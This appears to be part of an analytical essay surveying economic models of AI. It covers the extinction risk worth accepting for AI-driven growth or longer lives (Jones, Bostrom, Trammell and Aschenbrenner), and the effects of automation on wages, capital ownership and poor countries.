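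If the risk δ is 2% instead of 1%, the best choice at every curvature is never to run the AI. The first year of AI is worth the risk only if δ is below g/v, which is 1.67% here. Curvature therefore matters only when δ is below that threshold, where it determines how long to run the AI. Jones describes his two values for δ as "completely made up".

The risk is a matter of fact, though an uncertain one. The value of 6 describes how many times their annual consumption Americans think a year of life is worth, and applying it to all of humanity is a choice. With a curvature of 2, somebody who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 times their own consumption. At a risk of 2% a year, this person would want to run the AI for more than five years, while the average American would refuse to start. Jones makes the same point about poor countries in general, but the argument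 assumes that the growth reaches the poor.

Curvature is partly an empirical matter, since economists can estimate it from people's behaviour, and most studies put it above 1. But nobody has evidence about a whole society 55 times as rich as America. Jones's reason for avoiding the logarithm, which has a curvature of 1, is also partly moral. With a curvature of 1 or less, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, which he finds unappealing. Most people would agree, but if a planner picks the curvature for that reason, some of the caution in the result comes from a moral judgement.

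Neither the discount rate nor population size affects the result. In this model, the higher consumption and the loss from human extinction both last forever, so discounting shrinks them by the same proportion.

### Longer lives and people not yet born

In a second model, Jones treats the risk as a one-off and compares AI with an ordinary future, in which consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. He also considers a case in which AI improves medicine enough to halve the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the largest chance of extinction that society should accept.

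| What AI brings | Curvature 2 | Curvature 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and longer lives | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite consumption and longer lives | 30.4% | 26.9% |
| Infinite consumption, with more weight on the future | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| Infinite consumption and longer lives, with more weight on the future | 91.2% | 91.0% |

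In Jones's model, longer lives matter far more than infinite riches because extra years of life do not lose value as extra consumption does. The limits of 25 to 30% on acceptable extinction risk come almost entirely from the ratio of two discount rates. The planner discounts the future by 2% a year, 1% for time and 1% for the chance of dying. Halving the death rate lowers the discount rate to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more and so justifies a 25% risk of losing everything.

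Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. A 10% risk is above every limit in the table if AI does not lengthen lives and below every limit if it does. At that level of risk, the advice therefore depends on an uncertain fact, whether AI would cure ageing.

The last two rows show what happens when people not yet born count. Jones's formula uses the birth rate only to reduce the discount rate, so counting newborns has the same effect as being more patient. If a planner who discounts at 1% counts newborns as well as people alive now, and births add 1.45% to the population each year, her net rate falls to −0.45%, the rate used in those two rows. She becomes more careful if lives do not get longer, because extinction now destroys more, but she accepts a 91% chance of extinction if they do.

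That figure depends on the model's assumption that without AI the death rate would stay at 1% forever. If medicine achieved the same reduction on its own after a century, the acceptable risk, counting only the longer lives, would fall from 91% to about 38%. Jones also holds births per person constant, so longer lives make the population grow faster forever. In his alternative example, with a fixed number of births and no discounting, a planner accepts a risk of up to 50% for a doubling of life expectancy. If medicine would have achieved that doubling a century later anyway, the planner should accept almost no risk, since a century is a trivial part of an endless future. The high limits on acceptable risk are therefore a reason not to give up AI forever, but only a very weak reason not to delay it.

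### Counting only people alive now

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts only benefits and harms to existing people. This is a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. On the total view, extinction is also bad because it prevents every worthwhile life that would have followed. Bostrom wrote a good deal about those future lives in earlier work, but in this paper he leaves them for later.

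He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, since about 170,000 people die every day. An average person now has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, the average person would have 1,400. Launching it at once lengthens the average life if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everybody. The condition holds for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, x would have to be below 33%.

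The 97% also depends on valuing a year of life in the thirty-first century the same as a year now. At a discount rate of 3%, Bostrom's medium value, the limit drops to 44%. He concedes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, and he includes some of this caution in his later models.

Most of the paper is about when to launch. If safety research reduces the risk by 10% of its current level every year, waiting a year makes the launch safer, but about 2.5% of people die in the meantime. Under Bostrom's formula, the best time to launch is when these two effects balance, at a risk of (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r), where m0 is the present death rate, m1 the later one and r the rate of safety progress. The first two rows of the table apply his formulas. The third applies the same reasoning to a planner who cares only about whether humanity survives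 in the long run. For that planner, the danger of waiting is extinction from some other cause, which I set at the 0.1% a year that the Stern Review assumed.

| What counts | Launch when the risk falls to | Wait, if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life of people alive now | 19% | 9 years |
| The same, discounted at 3% a year | 15% | 11 years |
| Humanity's long-run survival | 1% | 38 years |

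Changing the discount rate moves the launch by two years, and changing whose lives count moves it by almost thirty.

In his fuller models, Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Old, sick and poor people have less to lose and should prefer an earlier launch, so giving them extra weight shortens the wait. Someone who thinks that years of life beyond about 70 add little would wait longer. Bostrom rejects that view because he suspects it reflects the miseries of old age, which superintelligence might cure.

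In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds this case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances, and worries that politicians might take *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* literally as a guide to policy. One answer, in the paper's online discussion, is that governments already make decisions on a narrower basis than Bostrom's, since they care little about people in other countries, let alone people in future millennia. That describes politics accurately, but it doesn't justify leaving future people out. A better defence is that the person-affecting view is one part of a fuller ethics, worth studying separately before combining it with the rest. On that reading, the paper estimates what people alive now would lose through delay, and nobody should use it alone to choose a date.

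Heavy discounting is another way to leave future people out, and it has odd consequences. In his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the Australian minister and economist Andrew Leigh points out that at a discount rate of 5% a year, Christopher Columbus's life counts for more than the lives of all eight billion people alive today.

### Whether standing still is safe

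Counting future generations does not always favour slowing down. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) examine how growth affects the chance that humanity survives indefinitely. They distinguish state risk, which comes from existing technologies such as nuclear weapons, from transition risk, which comes from developing new ones. Under state risk, stopping progress is fatal in the long run, because even a constant risk of 0.1% a year leaves only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years, and that chance keeps falling towards zero.

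In their main model, technology makes the world richer and more dangerous, and a planner can trade consumption for safety. A poor society spends nothing on safety, so the risk rises. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less and their lives are worth more to them, so they spend more on safety and the risk falls. Faster growth shortens the dangerous period. With a utility curvature of 1.5 and a present risk of 0.1% a year, the risk peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving forever. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

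Humanity can survive in this model only if curvature is above 1. The same assumption that leads Jones's planner to switch the AI off leads Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner to take more care as people get richer. Their finding that faster growth reduces the total risk holds at any discount rate. Whether faster growth is desirable still depends on caring about the distant future, because the jump also brings the most dangerous years forward by a decade, so old people who would have died before those years now face them.

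The jump lets the world skip a decade that carried about a 1.1% chance of extinction. If hurrying adds more than that to the risk of the AI transition itself, the jump does harm. If hurrying only moves the same AI risk to an earlier date, the jump still reduces the total risk. A general speed-up also differs from a speed-up of AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that faster growth can make extinction certain if it speeds up dangerous technologies while safety measures arrive at their old pace.

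The newer version, by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), covers transition risk more fully. If experiments become more dangerous when a society does many at once, there is a best speed of development, which is typically above zero and may be high. The paper, as quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, explains that stagnation is safe only if present technology poses no existential risk. This is a good objection to a permanent halt, but it doesn't establish how fast to develop a particular technology whose own risk is much larger than 0.1% a year.

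### Learning first, or paying for safety

Jones's planner knows the risk exactly, although the decision to start depends on it. With a curvature of 2, the best run is 11 years if δ is 0.5% and zero if it is 2%, so finding out which is right would be very useful. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model a society that learns about a technology's dangers over time, and the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually. In the published version, if the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster growth calls for slower adoption, because a more powerful technology can also do more harm. They model damage to society from misuse, not extinction, so their case for going slowly does not depend on valuing people not yet born.

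Tom Houlden added pauses to Jones's model in a forum post, also called *The AI Dilemma* (2024). A programming error, which he corrected in August 2025, had hidden some cases where pausing is best.

Society can also pay to make AI safer, an option that Jones left out in 2023. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the covid pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a death risk of about 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

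Jones's main example has a 1% chance of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, even if people care only about themselves. If they also care about as many future people as are alive today, the best share is 29.5%. When Jones drew the uncertain inputs at random ten million times, the best share for selfish people averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of the draws.

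Those zeros come from cases in which the risk is small or money does little to reduce it. Spending is worthwhile only if

effectiveness × years × value of the removable risk > 1

In the main example this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, where the last figure is in years of GDP. If spending were a fifth as effective, the result would be 0.6 and a selfish society should spend nothing. Counting future people triples it to 1.8, which makes spending worthwhile again. Counting them therefore changes whether society should spend only when safety research is fairly ineffective, and nobody has measured how effective it is.

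### A planner with no rivals

In the Jones, Bostrom and Trammell–Aschenbrenner calculations, one decision-maker weighs everybody's gains and losses. In a 2019 forum discussion of an early draft of Aschenbrenner's work, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter objected that countries, however rich, build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered. If so, wealth would not make the world safer. The objection also applies to AI companies. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that the danger depends on market structure, resources and institutions as well as on the technology, because these determine how developers divide their effort between speed and safety.

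Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for imperfect policy and conclude that faster growth usually raises the risk only if policy fails badly or speed itself is dangerous. A race between companies could involve both.

Bostrom accepts that nobody controls the date of superintelligence. He warns that a badly designed pause could push development into secret or military projects, or become a permanent ban. He finds a pause relatively attractive if the leading developer uses up its lead on safety work, because this needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates the present lead at a few months, whereas even his planner who counts only people now alive would wait nine years if the risk started at 50% and fell by a tenth a year.

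## Models of who gains: wages, ownership and poor countries

Most models of AI and growth represent everybody as a single average consumer, whose income can double while most people get poorer. Suppose that 90 workers own nothing and 10 owners hold all the machines. If AI doubles output and the workers' share of it falls from 60% to 25%, the workers' total income falls by a sixth.

| | Before AI | After AI |
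|---|---|---|
| Total income of the 90 workers | 60 | 50 |
| Total income of the 10 owners | 40 | 150 |
| Average income per person | 1 | 2 |

If wellbeing is the logarithm of income, the average consumer gains 0.69 from AI, or 69 for a hundred such people. Applying the same formula to each person's income gives a fall in total wellbeing, because the workers lose 16.4 in total and the owners gain 13.2. A transfer of 10 units from the owners, about 7% of their new income, would return the workers to their original income. A modeller who reports only the average is assuming that somebody makes this transfer, or that whether it happens does not matter.

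### Wages on the way to full automation

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model wages as AI advances towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task people can. They rank tasks by the computing power a machine needs to do them. Each year machines can do somewhat harder tasks. In the tasks machines can do, a unit of capital does as much as a worker, and only people can do the rest. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5.

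Workers earn more than machines only while they are scarce. If machines can do a share Φ of all tasks, and the economy has K units of capital and L workers, the wage premium disappears once

Φ/(1 − Φ) ≥ K/L

Beyond that point, the remaining human tasks cannot occupy everybody. Some workers have to compete with machines, which pulls every wage down to what a unit of capital earns. Korinek and Suh start with 4.6 units of capital per worker and machines doing 61% of tasks. With the same capital, wages fall to this level when machines can do 82% of tasks. The next table applies their wage formula, with the starting wage set at 100.

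| Share of tasks machines can do | Same capital | Twice the capital | Ten times the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 146 | 209 |
| 70% | 83 | 156 | 317 |
| 80% | 44 | 119 | 490 |
| 90% | 36 | 37 | 468 |
| 100% | 36 | 36 | 36 |

More capital protects wages only until machines can do everything. Korinek and Suh describe the period before then as a race between automation and capital accumulation, and simulate four versions of that race.

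| Scenario | Automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise forever, as output grows by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse; output later grows by 18% a year |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks at once, the rest slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

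The 5 and 20 years come from a 2023 estimate by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The endings differ mainly according to whether the model assumes that human tasks have a maximum difficulty. The human brain's finite computing capacity suggests that they do. If they don't, the result depends on how fast machines take over tasks. With Korinek and Suh's figures, wages grow fastest when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year, and eventually collapse if the rate is above 18%.

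Both questions are factual and their answers are uncertain, but society can also choose to reserve some work for humans. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. If there were enough of these jobs, wages would keep growing even when machines could do everything.

The results depend just as much on what the model includes. When Korinek and Suh add a natural resource in fixed supply, with a tenth of all income going to its owners, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and after 25 years workers earn no more than machines. When they instead let AI automate research, wages eventually rise without limit. They did not combine the fixed resource and automated research in one model.

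They also calculate what a government would do to make wages grow as fast as possible. In the baseline AGI scenario, it would start slowing automation in year 14. Wages would keep rising, but the economy would eventually give up almost all the output it could have had. This policy makes sense only for people who live on wages. In the model, a single household does all the work and owns all the capital, so it would be better off letting wages collapse. The case for slowing automation therefore depends on how ownership of the machines is divided, which the main model leaves out. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), a plain-language account of the four scenarios, concludes that governments need policies they can adapt as events unfold.

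Korinek and colleagues quantify the race between automation and capital for the United States in 2030. In their extreme scenario, output is 32% higher than it would be without AI, total wages are 0.5% higher and income from capital is 81% higher. Wages fall by 11.5% in office and professional jobs and rise by 34% in all other jobs, relative to the same baseline. The other jobs gain because AI does not do that work, which makes it scarcer.

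The average wage in this scenario is 9.7% higher than without AI. That figure depends on how much extra capital investors supply when the return on it rises. If the elasticity of capital supply is 1 instead of 3, the average wage is 9.2% lower than without AI, although output is still 21% higher. The elasticity is a matter of fact, but its value is uncertain, and whether a finance minister should expect the average worker to need help depends on it.

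### Wages after full automation

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks where wages settle once computers can do all work and computing power keeps growing. In a response titled *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) praise him for defining AGI in economic terms, as knowing how to turn computing power into any kind of useful work.

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, and live theatre probably is not. Computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. A worker then earns at most

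value of a unit of computing power × computing power needed to replace the worker

Because computing power is never free, this wage stays positive. But it stops growing while the economy expands, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers perform about 10^21. Eight billion brains would therefore have between 80,000 and 8 million times the computing power of today's computers. If computing power doubled every year, computers would match the brains in 16 to 23 years. Labour's share would be about half at that point and would keep shrinking.

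Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. Any group of workers could move to a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so in a competitive economy they must earn at least that much if they stay. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages fall by almost two thirds, to exactly what a worker with no machines could produce. Restrepo's argument does not apply there because workers who moved to a zone without AI would still need machines, and they would have to outbid the AI economy for them.

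Restrepo's proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. He accepts that it fails otherwise, though he expects AI to make land and energy more plentiful too. The proof also covers workers only as a group, so a translator's wage could fall while a plumber's rises.

Restrepo assumes that if patients prefer a human therapist, a machine could make up for it by using more computing power. Some patients might still prefer a human, however much computing power the machine used. If enough people insisted on human carers and considered care essential, labour would keep a share of income. Whether they will insist depends on what they value, so a modeller who assumes an answer also determines what the model predicts for wages in the long run.

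If computing power is scarce on the way to this future, automation comes gradually and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful and each advance in software spreads at once, some workers suddenly lose a large part of their income. Restrepo thinks policy should help workers share this risk. For the long run he suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and distributing the income from it.

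### Who owns the machines

When income moves from wages to capital, the distribution of income starts to resemble the distribution of wealth, which is more unequal. Growiec and colleagues cite Gini coefficients for the United States. The coefficient is 0 when everybody has the same and 1 when one person has everything. The US figure is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in listed companies.

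They compare taxes and payments that could counter this. Their conclusions depend on their view that computers and robots will be the bottleneck once AI can do all the thinking. Nearly all income then goes to the owners of this physical capital, while software, which is easy to copy, earns a shrinking share. Revenue from a "token tax" on the use of AI models would shrink relative to the economy. Two policies would keep working: a basic income paid from taxes on capital, and universal basic capital, which gives everybody an unsellable stake in capital.

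The advice against a token tax assumes that competition lowers software prices. Growiec and colleagues themselves describe the AI industry as prone to natural monopoly, and if a few firms kept prices high, the tax would keep its value. A token tax may also reduce inequality more than a capital tax in the short run, because fewer people own AI companies than own capital in general. It could therefore be a reasonable choice for a government planning ten years ahead, though a government planning fifty years ahead should avoid it.

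They deliberately impose no view on how much inequality is acceptable, but their choice of measure still involves one. They call a basic income neutral for inequality, apart from the taxes that pay for it, because an equal payment to everybody does not change the variance of incomes. If two people earn 10 and 90 and each receives 50, the gap stays at 80, but the richer person's income falls from 9 times the poorer person's to 2.3 times. The payment is therefore neutral only for somebody who judges inequality by the gap and not the ratio.

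### Rich and poor countries

Growiec and colleagues include one link between countries, the share of a country's capital and AI that foreigners own. Suppose the 90 workers and 10 owners were a whole country, and foreigners owned all its machines. Its output would double, but its people's income would fall from 60 to 50. By this arithmetic, a country's people lose from AI whenever foreigners own more than about 91% of its capital.

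Foreign ownership also makes the country look more equal, because the largest incomes go to people who live elsewhere. Growiec and colleagues point this out, and add that it makes no difference to a country's own population whether foreigners or an uncontrolled AI system take the profits. That is true from a national government's point of view, but a modeller who cared about the whole world would count the foreigners' income as a gain.

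Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), led by Eugenio Cerutti, modelled the world region by region in 2025. They made each country's productivity gain depend on how much of its economy AI affects, how well prepared it is, and whether it has access to the necessary data and technology. The gain in advanced economies could be more than twice that in low-income countries. Better preparation and access narrowed the gap but were unlikely to close it.

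According to IMF research from 2024, AI affects about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 26% in low-income countries. Suppose that AI cuts costs by a fifth wherever people use it, and that people use it in half of the affected jobs in rich countries and a fifth of those in poor countries.

| | Jobs affected | Share using AI | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich countries | 60% | 50% | 6.0% |
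| Poor countries | 26% | 20% | 1.0% |
| Poor countries with equal access | 26% | 50% | 2.6% |

Equal access more than doubles the poor countries' gain, but their gain is still less than half of the rich countries' because fewer of their people do work that AI affects. AI that helped with farming or building would change that, so the result also reflects what today's AI is good at.

The value of equal access depends on welfare weights. If average income is $1,000 in the poor countries and $50,000 in the rich ones, equal access adds about $16 a year for each person in the poor countries. In a model that counts every dollar the same, as regional climate models with Negishi weights do, this gain is very small. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income and everyone's wellbeing counts equally, each person's $16 is worth as much as about $800 given to a person in a rich country.

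The United Nations trade economist Clovis Freire compared low-, middle- and high-income countries in 2025. According to O'Neill and colleagues' summary, he predicts that AI will have only marginal effects on world output and employment but will increase inequality between countries. O'Neill and colleagues also list harms that poor countries bear and models of automation leave out, such as insecure work labelling data and the mining of materials for chips.

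Redistribution is therefore harder than it looks in a model of one country. A poor country cannot tax a data centre abroad that has replaced its call-centre workers, and owners can move their capital out of any country that taxes it. Growiec and colleagues report a proposal to base a company's contribution to a public fund on its sales in each country, which are harder to move than capital.

### Starting from a target

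The Bariloche and Leontief teams chose a social goal and calculated what reaching it would take. Economists have done very little of this for AI. O'Neill and colleagues come closest in spirit. They want AI to serve the "Doughnut", the economist Kate Raworth's picture of an economy that meets everybody's needs without exceeding the planet's limits, but they take their projections of output from other people's forecasts.

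| Scenario | Source | World income per person |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner | Grows by 30% a year from 2028 |
| Baseline AGI | Korinek and Suh | Growth rises to 18% a year by 2045 |
| Widespread adoption | Goldman Sachs | Grows by 2.7% a year until 2035, then 2.1% |
| Modest growth | Acemoglu | Grows by 2.2% a year |
| Human extinction | Book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | Falls to zero in 2031 |

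O'Neill and colleagues applied Acemoglu's estimate for the United States to the whole world, so even the modest scenario assumes that AI helps Mali as much as it helps the United States.

In a separate, hypothetical scenario for the Doughnut, AI improves health, education, energy access and connectivity but worsens employment, equality and social cohesion. It reduces pressure on land and pollution from fertiliser, but increases water use and worsens climate change. O'Neill and colleagues chose these effects to illustrate how to use the framework. They did not calculate how much AI, energy or redistribution would be needed to bring everybody above the minimum. They suggest that existing ecological models of the economy, such as EUROGREEN and COMPASS, could be used to assess AI scenarios.

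They make a good case for setting several minimums instead of maximizing one quantity. A fixed minimum for food would have exposed the hunger that the Bariloche model's life expectancy figures for Asia hid. Ruan also wants thresholds, with no shortfall offset by gains elsewhere, but leaves the formal model and its calibration to later work.

Korinek and colleagues come nearest to a target calculation for AI. They estimate the transfer needed to keep the total income of American office and professional workers in 2030 at the level it would have had without AI. In their extreme scenario, it is about 9% of GDP a year, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare together, and everybody else would still be more than 20% better off. In a less favourable case, where AI displaces many workers but adds only 7.2% to output, the transfer would take 84% of the gain. They note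 that nobody has made transfers of this size in response to a new technology.

These studies contain no comparable figure for the gap between countries, but the growth needed to narrow it is easy to calculate. To halve the income ratio between rich countries and the rest of the world in 25 years, incomes per person in the rest would have to grow about 2.8 percentage points a year faster. If AI raised growth in rich countries to 3% a year per person, the others would need 5.8%. Leontief's method would then give the investment in power stations, computers and schools needed for that growth, and how much of it poor countries would have to borrow.
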